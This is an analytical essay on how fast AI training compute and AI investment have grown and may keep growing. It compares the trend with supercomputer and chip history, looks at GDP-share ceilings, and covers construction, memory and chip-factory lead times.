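Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* tracks the training compute of models that were among the ten largest at release. It finds that growth slowed around 2018 to 4.2x a year, or a doubling every 5.8 months. That rate excludes two versions of AlphaGo that used most of their compute on simulated games. Including them lowers growth after 2018 to 3.3x a year, because they raise the starting point from which later growth is measured.

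Lyzhov (2021), in *AI and Compute trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, found that the compute used in the largest training run doubled less than once between 2018 and 2021, after doubling about ten times in the previous three years. GPT-3, the largest run of 2020, used only about 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. Staying on OpenAI's trend would have required a run about 100 times larger than GPT-3, costing $200 million to $1.5 billion.

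### Why the surge ended

Developers fell behind the trend almost immediately, when they could still afford much larger projects. Carey estimated that AlphaGo Zero cost about $10 million, including preliminary experiments, and that the richest technology companies could spend up to $20 billion on one project. The largest project cost about 1/2,000 of that limit when the trend broke. By Carey's calculation, private companies could have stayed on the trend for another 3.5 to 4.5 years. Carey had presented the figures as upper bounds, and the outcome shows that such bounds can be far above the spending level at which a trend actually breaks.

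Epoch AI's tentative explanation is that early deep-learning experiments were small compared with the computing power already available. Once researchers saw that larger runs worked, they could scale up quickly with existing hardware. Beyond about 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, they needed large dedicated clusters and better chips, which took longer to build. Sevilla and colleagues also cite the chip shortage of 2020 to 2022, when some graphics chips in Germany and Austria sold for up to three times the list price, and the difficulty of splitting one model across many chips. Companies may also have trained larger models without disclosing them.

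Language models followed a similar path a few years later. Training compute for the ten largest models grew about 10x a year when Epoch AI fitted a single trend from 2017 to 2024, but only about 5x a year after mid-2020. By then, language models had caught up with the largest AI systems of any kind. The rapid growth in RL compute since 2024 also started from a small share of the budget. In all three cases, the early growth rate mainly reflects how far developers could scale before reaching the limits of their existing resources.

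Spending growth fell by enough to account for the slower growth in compute. Carey's figures imply that spending grew six- to ninefold a year during the surge. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) estimate in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* that the cost of training the most compute-intensive models has risen 2.4x a year since 2016 (95% interval 2.0x to 3.1x). Compute growth fell from about 10x to 4.2x a year, a slightly smaller proportional drop.

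This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because analysts often calculate the cost of a run from its compute. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023) divides each system's compute by the amount of computing power a dollar bought at the time. It assumes that every developer used its chips at 35% of peak speed and replaced them after two years. If prices follow a smooth trend, estimated spending growth slows whenever compute growth does, whatever the real cause. The report found that the cost of all notable systems rose about 3.1x a year from 2009 to 2022, but the cost of large systems rose only 1.6x a year after late 2015. The AlphaGo runs lowered the second figure by raising the trend's starting point.

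In Epoch AI's breakdown of growth since 2018, using more chips contributed about 40% of the increase in training compute for the ten largest models and 48% for the five largest. Buying more chips remained the largest single source of growth after the surge.

All of this concerns an input to AI rather than its capability. METR's time-horizon series begins with GPT-2 in 2019, so it can't show whether capability growth also slowed when compute growth did. *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”* (Garfinkel, 2019) argued that OpenAI's finding should make people less optimistic about future progress. If compute had grown faster than anyone realised, each doubling had added less capability than people thought. For example, someone who believed compute was growing 4x a year when it was really growing 10x would overestimate the capability gain per doubling by two thirds. Progress would also depend on growth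 that was harder to sustain. Garfinkel notes that people in other fields usually treat fast-rising research costs as bad news, as Bloom and colleagues do for chips.

### Supercomputers before and after 2013

The TOP500 list, which has ranked the world's 500 fastest supercomputers since 1993, gives a longer record. Erich Strohmaier, one of its compilers, told Data Center Knowledge that performance grew about 80% a year until 2013 and about 40% a year afterwards, so the doubling time rose from 14 months to 25. TOP500 (2018) puts the combined speed of all 500 systems at 1.17 trillion operations a second in 1993 and 1.21 quintillion in 2018, about a million times higher. Strohmaier's rounded growth rates imply a similar rise, of about 690,000-fold. If growth had stayed at 80% a year, the combined speed in 2018 would have been about 3.5 times higher.

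From 1993 to 2013, supercomputers improved faster than chips did because builders used better chips and also put more of them into each system, according to a separate TOP500 article. If each chip had doubled in speed every two years, better chips would have contributed about a thousandfold increase over that period. The remaining 125-fold increase would have come mainly from larger systems. After 2013, supercomputer performance doubled almost exactly every two years, as one would expect if buyers had stopped adding chips.

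The slowdown began at the bottom of the list. According to The Next Platform, the slowest of the 500 systems fell below its trend in June 2008, while the combined performance of all 500 stayed on trend until June 2013. The list's compilers, quoted in The Register (2014), explained that new, very large systems had made up for slower growth further down. When buyers stopped adding such systems, growth in the total slowed too.

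It's less clear that a shortage of money caused the slowdown. Growth stayed low long after the economy recovered from the recession that began in 2007, which some observers had blamed. The Next Platform's *The Calm Before The Exascale Storm* attributes the slowdown to the end of Dennard scaling, the pattern by which smaller transistors could run faster without using more power. After that, a faster machine needed more electricity, so owners got less from each replacement, and they also replaced their machines less often. The TOP500 ranks machines by speed rather than cost, so its data can't separate the effect of smaller budgets from that of less improvement per dollar.

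AI developers have since shown that higher spending can still speed up the growth of computing performance. Pilz and colleagues found that the speed of the leading AI clusters grew 2.5x a year from 2019 to early 2025, while their hardware cost grew 1.9x a year. Speed per dollar therefore grew about 1.3x a year, close to the TOP500's growth rate after 2013. The comparison is rough because AI clusters use less precise arithmetic than the TOP500's test, but it suggests that most of the faster growth depends on rising budgets.

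### Chips in the late 1990s

In the 1990s, chip makers began introducing new generations every two years instead of three. Each generation cuts the width of the smallest feature by about 30%, which roughly doubles the number of transistors per unit area. Density growth therefore rose from about 26% a year to 41%. Industry records differ on when the change happened, with plausible dates from 1993 to 1998.

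Prices changed much more. Quality-adjusted microprocessor prices fell by 30% a year from 1988 to 1994, 63% a year from 1994 to 2001, and 40% a year from 2001 to 2004. The economist Dale Jorgenson linked the faster decline to the shorter chip generations.

Shrinking profit margins account for some of the faster fall in chip prices, however. Aizcorbe (2002) found in *Why Are Semiconductor Prices Falling So Fast?* that Intel's markups on microprocessors shrank substantially during this period. Falling markups explain most of the faster decline in memory chip prices after 1995, when manufacturers had just added a lot of capacity. Heavy investment can therefore lower prices by creating a glut, even if the technology improves no faster than before. Once the glut clears, margins recover and prices fall more slowly.

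After 2001, despite the slump in the technology sector, chip manufacturers still introduced new generations about every two years, at least until 2004. Intel's production cost per transistor on its most advanced chips fell by about 35% a year from 1995 to 2005, with no visible break in 2001. The apparent slowdown in price declines came mostly from recovering profit margins and other changes outside the technology itself.

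Official price data later suggested another slowdown that probably didn't happen. Newswise's *New study suggests that rapid innovation in semiconductors provides hope* reports that Intel stopped cutting the prices of its older chips after 2006, which distorted the official index. The economists Byrne, Oliner and Sichel measured the chips' performance instead and found that quality-adjusted prices had kept falling quickly. The same problem could affect estimates of price-performance for AI chips, because a shortage or a price war can change within months how much performance a dollar buys.

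Of these cases, the faster chip generations are the best sign that a speed-up in research can outlast a boom. But none of these estimates measures how much extra research the faster generations required, or whether chip makers cut that research after 2001. The pace may have held because chip makers kept up their research spending. Burg and Ausubel's data on Intel chips also suggest some later slowing, with density doubling about every 22 months in the wave centred on 1999 and every 29 months in the next one.

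### What remained after the surges

The table compares the doubling times. For prices, it gives the time they took to halve.

| Series | Before | At the fastest | Afterwards | Evidence on spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute of the largest AI training runs | 21–24 months | 3.4 months (2012–2017) | 5.8 months | Cost per run rose 6–9x a year, then about 2.4x |
| Combined speed of the TOP500 | | 14 months (to 2013) | 25 months | Indirect |
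| Transistors in a given area | 36 months | 24 months (from the 1990s) | 24 months (to 2004) | None on extra research |
| Quality-adjusted microprocessor prices | 23 months | 8 months (1994–2001) | 16 months | Prices mix costs with margins |

After the surge, AI training compute stayed at the higher level it had reached and kept about half of the increase in its growth rate. Spending continued to grow, though more slowly, so compute didn't return to its old two-year doubling. Over the six years after 2018, OpenAI's trend would have given 21 doublings and the pre-2012 trend three, while Epoch AI's estimate implies about 12. A forecaster in 2018 who assumed that the surge would continue would have overestimated compute by a factor of several hundred, and one who assumed a return to the pre-2012 trend would have underestimated it by a similar factor.

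The supercomputer record is a better guide to what would happen if AI budgets stopped growing. Training compute would still increase, but only about as fast as hardware gets cheaper. Developers would keep the larger clusters they had bought and could replace them as long as revenue or investors covered the cost. If budgets fell, the next clusters might be smaller than steady budgets would have allowed.

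These cases don't settle whether algorithmic progress would continue if compute growth slowed. Chip research is the closest parallel, because companies had to find new techniques for each generation. It kept its faster pace through a market slump, which is weak evidence that algorithms would keep improving too. But chip makers could test new processes without ever larger factories, while AI researchers may need ever larger experiments.

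Two other well-known cases, DNA sequencing and particle accelerators, have spending data too broad to show how much extra money changed the slope of the trend. The cost of reading DNA fell sharply after about 2007, but the budget of the Human Genome Project covered much more than better sequencing machines. Particle accelerators reached much higher energies over decades of public funding, but their budgets also pay for tunnels, detectors and staff.

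People also remember these cases because the trends changed, so the cases are weak evidence of how often extra money speeds up a technology. AI itself is a counterexample. Its funding went through several booms and busts between 1959 and 2012, yet OpenAI found that they had little effect on the compute used to train systems. OpenAI's estimates for those years are accurate only to within about a factor of ten, so they could miss a modest change, but not one as large as the surge after AlexNet.

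## How long spending can outgrow the economy

Growth in training compute slowed after 2018 even though developers could have afforded much larger runs. The size of the economy sets a firmer limit, because investment in AI can grow faster than gross domestic product (GDP) only until it reaches the largest share of output that investors and customers will fund. Nobody knows how large that share is, but AI investment has been growing so fast that it would reach a much larger share only a few years after a smaller one.

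### The arithmetic of a rising share

Suppose AI investment is a share *x* of GDP and can't rise above a ceiling *x*<sub>max</sub>. If spending grows at the continuous rate *s* and output at the rate *e*, the share grows at *s* − *e* and reaches the ceiling after

$$t=\frac{\ln(x_{\max}/x)}{s-e}$$

years. Take a share of 0.8%, spending that grows 65% a year after inflation, and output that grows 3%. The continuous rates are 0.50 and 0.03, so the share grows at a rate of 0.47. It reaches 2% after about 1.9 years and 5% after about 3.9. At these rates, doubling the ceiling adds only a year and a half.

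The growth rate of spending matters more. If spending grew 30% a year, its share of output would take almost eight years to reach 5%. If spending doubled every year, it would take less than three. The growth rates of spending and output should either both be real or both be nominal, because comparing nominal spending with real output makes the share seem to reach the ceiling sooner than it would.

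Once spending reaches its ceiling as a share of the economy, it can grow only as fast as output, assumed here to be 3% a year. If price-performance improves 1.4x a year, the computing power bought each year then grows 1.44x a year (1.03 × 1.4), compared with 2.3x during the surge in spending.

Growth in the total stock of computing power slows more gradually, because most hardware is still new at the end of a surge and little of it needs replacing. If owners retire a quarter of their hardware each year, growth falls from 2.3x a year to about 1.9x in the first year after spending reaches the ceiling, 1.6x in the second and 1.5x in the third.

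### How large the share is now

Estimates of AI investment in 2026 run from 0.8% to 2.4% of US GDP, mainly because they count different things.

The lowest estimate comes from *The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP* (Juniewicz, 2026), an analysis for Epoch AI. It covers spending in the United States on AI data centres, computing hardware and networking equipment in the first quarter of 2026. Official statistics don't separate AI computers from others, so Epoch AI extends the 2015–2022 trend in computer spending as a share of GDP and attributes all spending above that trend to AI. Spending on computing infrastructure of all kinds was about 1.5% of GDP, roughly twice its earlier average.

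Goldman Sachs' *Global AI Investment Is Forecast to Exceed $1 Trillion in 2026* (2026) starts from company accounts. The bank's economists take capital expenditure by the hyperscalers (the largest cloud companies), subtract its 2022 level, and add spending by private and foreign companies. They then estimate the US share of the total from the locations of announced projects.

The highest share comes from Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, a National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) working paper. They divide the total capital expenditure of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle by US GDP. The total includes sites abroad and spending unrelated to AI, such as Amazon's warehouses.

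| Measure | Period | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI infrastructure in the US (Juniewicz) | First quarter of 2026 | about $250 billion a year | 0.8% of US GDP |
| AI investment in the US (Goldman Sachs) | 2026 forecast | $581 billion | 1.8% of US GDP |
| AI investment worldwide (Goldman Sachs) | 2026 forecast | $1 trillion | 0.9% of world GDP |
| All capital expenditure by five US firms (Wachter and Wachter) | 2026 forecast | $755 billion | 2.4% of US GDP |

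Timing explains little of the gap between the first two rows. If investment started the year at 0.8% of GDP and grew 65% a year, it would average just under 1% for 2026. The rest of the gap must come from what each estimate includes. Goldman Sachs also checked its US figure against official data and got a similar result, so analysts can reach quite different totals from the same kind of statistics.

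Each method has a weakness that may grow with time. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), a note by Federal Reserve economists, points out that hyperscalers increasingly lease data centres, which their capital expenditure figures may leave out. Estimates based on a pre-2023 trend also become less reliable as other changes affect computer spending. Apricitas' *America's $1T AI Gamble* uses a much broader measure, counting all investment in data centres, computers and software, and arrives at 3.5% of GDP, but much of that software is unrelated to AI.

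The choice of definition has a large effect on the forecast. Starting from 1.8% instead of 0.8% brings any ceiling forward by 1.7 years.

Financial analysts already expect spending to level off as a share of GDP. Goldman Sachs forecasts 2.5% of US GDP in 2027 and 2.8% in 2028. *The AI Capex Boom Is Building Twice as Fast* (Slok, 2026) reports a consensus forecast that hyperscalers will spend roughly 3% of GDP every year from 2027 to 2029, up from 1.4% in 2025. At a constant share, hyperscaler spending would stop outgrowing the economy after 2027. But these forecasts may be too low, and Goldman Sachs's strategists consider the consensus for 2027 too conservative.

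### Where earlier booms peaked

Past investment surges give a rough idea of how high spending could rise as a share of GDP. Robeco's *Intelligent infrastructure*, an asset manager's newsletter, cites Exante Data's estimate that US railway investment peaked at 6% of GDP in the 1880s. Advisor Perspectives' *AI spending boom massive not unprecedented* (2025) reports the same 6% from the technology analyst Paul Kedrosky. The two figures probably share a source. A Hacker News commenter, tripletao, quotes an academic working paper that puts investment in an earlier railway boom at 4.3% of GDP for 1848 to 1854, and at 2.5% to 2.9% for whole decades from the 1830s to the 1850s.

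Slok puts the peak in telecoms spending at 1.2% of GDP in 2000, while Wachter and Wachter put it at about 1.5%. Kedrosky's figure of 1% is for 2020, during the buildout of 5G mobile networks. The peak for electrification is harder to estimate. Goldman Sachs gives a single range of 2% to 5% for the peaks of earlier general-purpose technologies, which economists usually take to include electricity.

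The table applies these peaks to AI, again with spending growing 65% a year and output 3%.

| Ceiling | Precedent | Time from a share of 0.8% | Time from a share of 1.8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2% | Telecoms in 2000 | 0.9 years | already passed |
| 2% | Low end of the general-purpose range | 1.9 years | 0.2 years |
| 5% | High end of the general-purpose range | 3.9 years | 2.2 years |
| 6% | Railways in the 1880s | 4.3 years | 2.6 years |

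These peaks show where investors stopped, and the economy may have been able to support much more. Telecom investment collapsed after 2000 because companies had built far more fibre-optic capacity than customers needed. According to Slok, housing investment later reached 6.6% of GDP before it also collapsed.

AI hardware also wears out faster than a railway. Kedrosky, quoted in Willison (2025), calls data centres short-lived assets that need frequent hardware replacement. If chips last about four years, companies must keep spending heavily just to maintain their existing computing power. That could make investors less willing to support spending at as high a share of the economy as the railways reached, though cheaper and faster chips make each replacement more powerful.

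### Nesov's slowdown calculation

In *Slowdown After 2028*, Nesov (2025) applied similar reasoning to the largest training systems instead of total spending. He estimated the speed and cost of the systems behind successive generations of models and extended the trend to 2030.

| Year | System | Speed (FLOP per second) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 24,000 A100 chips, used for GPT-4 | 7 × 10<sup>18</sup> | |
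| 2024 | 100,000 H100 chips | 1 × 10<sup>20</sup> | $4–5 billion |
| 2026 | 400,000–500,000 Blackwell chips, at OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas | 1.1 × 10<sup>21</sup> | $22–28 billion |
| 2028 | Trend | 1.5 × 10<sup>22</sup> | $140 billion |
| 2030 | Trend | 1.9 × 10<sup>23</sup> | $770 billion |

Computing speed grows about 3.55x a year, with cost growing 2.35x and better price-performance accounting for the rest. Nesov considered a $140 billion system borderline plausible, but thought a $770 billion one probably couldn't be built unless AI had become far more capable by then. Once budgets stop growing, speed would grow only as fast as price-performance improves, about 1.4x a year. Repeating the 2,000-fold increase from 2022 to 2028 would then take 22 years, until about 2050.

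The cost estimates depend partly on chip makers' profit margins. One commenter objected that Nvidia's margins would shrink, cutting the cost of a data centre by 30% to 60%. Nesov replied that even a 60% saving would replace less than three of the 22 years of slow growth, because it could happen only once. If margins fell before 2030, the saving would also speed up the present surge and make the later slowdown look sharper.

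Another commenter started from chip production instead of budgets. AI chipmakers were using only 5% to 10% of the most advanced capacity at TSMC, the main manufacturer, and could take more of it before they needed new factories. The commenter expected that over the following decades AI chip output would grow about 1.3x a year and performance per unit of chip area 1.2x, or 1.56x combined. Nesov reached nearly the same rate by allowing budgets to grow 1.1x a year as AI spread through the economy, which brings the second 2,000-fold increase forward to about 2045. Both expected growth to slow to roughly a third of its current pace on a logarithmic scale.

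The estimate could also be too high. Chip companies pay for research out of their sales, so price-performance might improve more slowly if spending on chips stopped growing. Nesov agreed that this would deepen the slowdown, but expected research funded during the boom to take years to reach the market.

Budgets have grown faster than Nesov assumed when he wrote that the largest technology companies could afford about $80 billion of capital expenditure a year. Wachter and Wachter report 2026 forecasts of $200 billion for Amazon and $180 billion for Alphabet. A $140 billion system therefore no longer looks far beyond what one company can afford, although these budgets also pay for cloud services and many other sites. A $770 billion system would still cost slightly more than the five largest firms' combined budgets for 2026. Nesov thought the site for a $140 billion system might not open until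 2029 to 2031, because few companies had announced plans on that scale.

### Earlier forecasts of a spending limit

Forecasters have predicted an end to AI's spending growth before. In 2018, Carey asked how long the US government could keep up with the surge in compute if private companies could not. He assumed the government might spend 1% of GDP, about $200 billion, on one AI experiment, which would extend the trend for five to six years. If specialised chips made computing a thousand times cheaper than expected, the trend could last three to four years longer.

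Carey took the 1% figure from the Manhattan Project. But his source compares three years of the project's costs with one year's GDP, so annual spending was closer to a third of a percent of GDP. NASA's budget peaked at about 0.5% of GDP during the Apollo programme.

Carey's $20 billion ceiling for private companies also proved far too low, although the trend broke long before costs came near it. He based the ceiling on Amazon's and Google's research budgets in 2017, and Amazon alone now plans ten times as much capital expenditure in one year. Research budgets and capital expenditure aren't directly comparable, but the difference shows how quickly a ceiling based on current budgets can become outdated.

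Lohn and Musser (2022) repeated the exercise in *AI and Compute*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), using Google's cloud prices. If the old trend continued, one training run would cost as much as the $3.5 billion National Ignition Facility by October 2022, the $13 billion search for the Higgs boson by May 2023, and a year of the Apollo programme by October 2024. The cost would exceed US GDP in June 2026.

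Cheaper computing hardly changed the result. If the compute that a dollar buys doubled every four years, the last date moved to November 2026, and if it doubled every two years, to May 2027. Errors in the comparisons also matter little, because the doubling time is only 3.4 months. Lohn and Musser put Apollo's cost at 2.2% of GDP a year, about four times Carey's figure, but using Carey's figure brings the date forward by only seven months.

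They concluded that the trend would break within two to three years, if it hadn't already. It already had, since by their own estimates GPT-3 used less than a fifth of the compute that the trend required in 2020. In July 2025, the trend would have required a training run about a thousand times larger than Grok 4's, the largest with a public estimate.

Their broader expectation that progress would depend more on algorithms and less on adding compute is harder to judge, because methods and data have improved while compute has kept growing. A later CSET brief, *Summary of Scaling AI*, noted slower compute growth in the early 2020s and suggested that demand for the largest models was weakening. Capital expenditure by the five largest firms then rose from $150 billion in 2023 to a forecast $755 billion in 2026.

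Other forecasters thought spending could grow further. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2024) judged that private companies could fund growth in effective compute to about a million times GPT-4's level without government help.

Forecasts of the cost of a single training run can also overlook that a developer's total spending may reach its limit first. In its 2023 study of training costs, Epoch AI treated $233 billion, or 1% of US GDP in 2021, as an important threshold for one run. If a developer used only a tenth of its R&D compute on that run, as OpenAI did in 2024, all of its R&D compute would cost about $2.3 trillion, or more than 7% of US GDP in 2026. The developer would probably run out of funds long before one run cost 1% of GDP.

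### Revenue as a source of funds

Spending could reach a higher ceiling if AI brings in enough revenue. Investors who would refuse to devote 5% of GDP to an unproven technology may agree once customers are paying enough to cover the cost. In the discussion of his forecast, Nesov suggested that a product mildly useful to everyone might earn its maker about $100 billion a year, as the largest technology companies' businesses do. If AI could do much of people's work, the market would be some part of the world's wages, which total tens of trillions of dollars.

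The revenue needed depends on how fast spending is growing. Wachter and Wachter assume that AI hardware loses 25% of its value each year and that investors require a 15% return. Every $100 of installed hardware must therefore earn $40 a year after running costs. While spending grows 65% a year, the installed hardware is worth about 1.3 times a year's spending, so it needs to earn only about half that spending each year.

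Once spending grows only as fast as the economy, installed hardware builds up to about 3.6 times annual spending, and the required earnings rise to 1.4 times annual spending. Holding AI investment at 2% of US GDP would then require earnings of about 2.9% of GDP, or $900 billion a year at 2026 output, and holding it at 5% would require about $2.3 trillion a year. Earnings that seem sufficient during a boom could be far too low to support the same level of spending afterwards.

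Fast-growing revenue could still let spending rise for several more years. But some of cloud companies' revenue comes from AI developers that are spending investors' money. Wachter and Wachter base their estimate of Amazon's 2027 expenditure partly on commitments by OpenAI and Anthropic to use its chips, and those commitments depend on the developers' ability to pay. Like investment, revenue can't grow much faster than the economy forever, because customers' spending on AI is limited by their incomes.

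### GATE and the value of automation

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) supports a much higher ceiling. In this economic model, more compute lets AI automate more tasks, automation raises output, and part of the extra output pays for more compute. A hypothetical planner divides output between consumption and investment to make a representative household as well off as possible over its lifetime.

In *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025), the model's optimal AI investment for 2025 was $25 trillion, or 24% of world output. The figure is so high because workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, and full automation would let AI capture much of that value. If automation were worth the full $50 trillion a year, spending $25 trillion to bring it forward by six months would roughly pay for itself.

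Potlogea and Ho then added more cautious assumptions to the model. When they assumed that AI companies capture only part of the benefits of their research, initial investment barely changed. When they added a 50% chance that AI can never automate more than 30% of tasks, initial investment fell to about 15% of world output, still many times the actual level. They suggested that companies may be investing too little, but they couldn't identify the main reason for the gap and acknowledged that investors might see important errors in the model.

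The $25 trillion estimate has several likely sources of error. The model assumes that AI can replace people at every task without extra equipment such as robots, and Epoch AI itself called the immediate jump in investment unrealistic. In a review that Epoch AI published, the economist Ben Golub pointed out that companies in a market might invest less than the model's planner, because others share the benefits of their research, or more, because each hopes to dominate the market. The estimate is therefore better evidence of how valuable full automation would be than of how much anyone will spend to get it.

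Even a ceiling that high would delay the slowdown only briefly. Spending that starts at 0.9% of world GDP and grows 65% a year would reach 5% in 3.6 years, 15% in six and 24% in seven.

### Faster growth from AI itself

AI could also delay the ceiling by making the economy grow faster. Wachter and Wachter tried to use technology companies' investment to infer how much growth those companies expect. In their model, a company keeps investing until the return on the last dollar just covers its cost, so an increase in productivity raises the amount of capital the company wants by the same factor.

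They treat the $155 billion that the five firms spent in 2022 as replacement of worn-out capital. At 25% a year, that implies an initial stock of $620 billion. Investment from 2024 to 2027 adds up to $2,452 billion, including forecasts, and must both replace old hardware and enlarge the stock. The implied increase in productivity is

$$\frac{2{,}452/620+1-0.25}{1+3\times0.25}\approx 2.7$$

Wachter and Wachter calculate that a single 2.7-fold rise in AI-sector productivity would add about 5 percentage points to cumulative GDP growth by 2030. They assume a 50% chance of another such boom in each of two years, and if both occur, the gain is 58 points. Spread over four years, the 5-point gain would delay reaching the 5% ceiling in the first worked example by little more than a month, and the 58-point gain would delay it by about 15 months.

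The inference depends on companies being right about their investments. Windfall Trust's *AI firms are spending as if a boom is coming* says the figures measure firms' beliefs well, but that estimating productivity from them requires further assumptions. Wachter and Wachter themselves point out that companies may be in a bubble, or that each may be building for a market it expects to dominate when only one of them can. Also, three quarters of the $2,452 billion is forecast spending for 2026 and 2027, and none of the five firms has issued formal guidance for 2027.

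Other evidence points to smaller gains so far. Wachter and Wachter cite economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise total productivity by only about 0.7 percentage points over ten years. Soto and colleagues found no clear acceleration in productivity in the industries most exposed to AI. They add that gains from earlier general-purpose technologies came years after the investment, so the absence of gains from AI in 2026 doesn't rule out later ones.

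AI spending has already raised GDP growth more directly, because construction and equipment count as output. Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) reports an estimate by Federal Reserve economists that AI spending contributed 0.73 percentage points of the 2.1% annualised growth in the first quarter of 2026, even though much of the equipment was imported. This contribution can't keep the boom going, because it would largely disappear once spending levelled off.

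Wachter and Wachter's own model also implies slower investment growth after 2027, because once the extra hardware is in place, companies need only replace what wears out. Without another boom, annual investment falls from $1,090 billion in 2027 to $441 billion in 2031. With one more boom, it is about $1,190 billion in 2031, slightly above the 2027 level. With two, it reaches $3,190 billion, average growth of about 31% a year from 2027, which is less than half the 65% in the worked example.

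## Construction times, chips and power

Even a developer with unlimited funds has to wait for someone to build its data centres, chips and power supply. The wait is short for small purchases because the equipment already exists. Larger purchases require construction that takes years, so compute growth could slow even while investors are willing to spend more.

### Lead times

Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho made this argument for Epoch AI in September 2025. They define lead time as the time between planning a project to build an AI model and deploying the model. The table gives their estimates for different levels of investment in compute.

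| Investment in compute | Main cause of delay | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Renting chips | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buying chips | About 6 months |
| $3 billion | Building a data centre | 1–2 years |
| $10–30 billion | Building a very large data centre or power plant | 2–3 years |
| $30 billion | Upgrading a chip factory | About 2 years |
| $300 billion | Building a new leading-edge chip factory | 4–5 years |

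Google Cloud's customers can reserve chips a few days ahead, but Meta waited six months for 10,000 of them. A chip maker that upgrades a factory waits 12 to 18 months for new machines, then has to install them and learn to run them reliably. A new factory takes about three years to build in Arizona, and permits can add several more years.

Edelman and Ho conclude that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to lead times. When they wrote, OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of compute, growing 2.2x a year. On that trend, a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2030, but longer lead times would delay it to about 2035.

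### Why waiting for returns slows growth

Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion is less than two tenfold steps, so the last project's lead time would be less than two years longer than today's. The delay is five years because Edelman and Ho expect investors to proceed in stages. If investors ordered every project well ahead, long lead times alone wouldn't slow growth, but they would have to commit hundreds of billions of dollars before knowing what the previous models had earned. Investors reacted with disbelief in early 2024 when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure.

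If investors wait for the results of one stage before funding the next, the time between stages includes the lead time. Suppose each stage is ten times as large as the last, and investors need a year to judge its returns. With a one-year lead time, compute grows tenfold every two years, or 3.2x a year. With a four-year lead time, it grows tenfold every five years, or 1.6x a year.

A simple calculation reproduces the 2035 date. Compute initially takes a year to grow 2.2x, and the time needed for each further 2.2x lengthens by a year for every tenfold increase since 2025. The delays total about five years by the time compute is worth $1 trillion, when growth has slowed to about 1.3x a year. Edelman and Ho also give a lower figure of eight months per tenfold increase, which would cut the total delay to a little over three years. They consider even four months plausible, which would cut it to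 about a year and a half.

Edelman and Ho list several ways to shorten the wait. xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days, although such projects typically take one to two years. Companies can build a large site in phases and apply for permits before they have raised all the money. Investors might also use better benchmarks to judge what a model is worth before its release. Edelman and Ho still expect a slowdown, but they are less sure how large it will be.

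Developers' spending had not slowed by late 2026. Epoch AI's page *AI scaling* reports that compute spending is growing 4x a year at Anthropic and 3x at OpenAI. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Developers are also committing money further ahead. Anthropic signed a $100 billion computing contract with Amazon covering the next decade, according to Tom's Hardware's *Skyrocketing component prices push Big Tech capex to record $725 billion* (2026). Contracts like this let suppliers start work on one stage before the returns from the previous stage are known. The spending so far is only an early test of the argument, because the longest lead times in the table apply to much larger investments.

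Construction already limits the size of the largest single site. In June 2026, Epoch AI expected no data centre to be much larger than SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. It expected two new sites, QTS Cedar Rapids and Meta's Hyperion, to bring the size of the largest site back to trend by early 2028. After reviewing all known candidates, it thought growth faster than the trend was unlikely before the end of 2028, so even a very large new budget would probably not produce a bigger site sooner.

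### Memory and leading-edge chips

The sharpest shortage in 2026 was in memory. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips mounted next to the processor, and manufacturers make more of it partly by producing less ordinary memory. Tom's Hardware reports that contract prices for DRAM, the main type of working memory, rose about 95% in the first quarter. The market research firm TrendForce projected that they would rise around another 60% in the second, which would more than triple prices in six months. In August, TrendForce expected memory to remain scarce through 2027, according to *NVIDIA GPU price rise pushes up AI infrastructure costs* in The New Indian Express.

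Leading-edge processors were also scarce. According to Exame's *TSMC tem lucro recorde com IA* (2026), TSMC's managers said in October that demand for AI chips still far exceeded what the company could supply. Yet Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026) reports that TSMC kept its capital budget for the year at $60–64 billion. The company plans to spend more over the next few years, but a larger budget in October could have added little capacity before 2028.

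TSMC gave dates for its new factories at the same investor conference, which 聯合新聞網's *整理包／「掌握每一個機會」產業景氣風向球 台積電法說會八大重點一次看* (2026) summarises. A second factory in Arizona should start production in the third quarter of 2027, slightly ahead of schedule. An additional factory in Tainan should follow in the first half of 2028, and a second one in Japan is due to start the same year. TSMC also expects to more than double its capacity for 2-nanometre chips, its newest generation, in 2027.

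The Tainan factory would open less than two years after the announcement, whereas Edelman and Ho allow four to five years for a new factory. This suggests that their estimate is too long for a manufacturer expanding in Taiwan, although TSMC may have prepared the project before announcing it. TSMC can add some capacity even faster by converting equipment from an older generation, as *台積電法說四大焦點 穩定軍心* (周, 2026) describes.

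Suppliers also look for evidence before they expand. TSMC sent teams to the United States to check whether customers' data centres and power supplies would be ready for its chips, according to 聯合新聞網's *台積電法說會／全年美元營收估增44% AI 需求強勁、2奈米加速放量* (2026). TSMC's chairman was satisfied with their findings and promised to expand at full speed, but said the company was planning cautiously for 2027 because of rising component prices and an uncertain economy. A chip factory is useful for many years, so if demand collapses soon after one opens, TSMC loses more than its customers.

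Packaging, the step that joins processors to HBM, was an earlier bottleneck. TSMC, whose main packaging method is called CoWoS, said in October that demand was strong and that it would provide enough capacity. Output of finished chips can jump despite these shortages. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom, which supplies Google's AI chips, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter, 65% more than in the second. Because the newer chips were also faster, the total computing power shipped doubled.

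### Power and the grid

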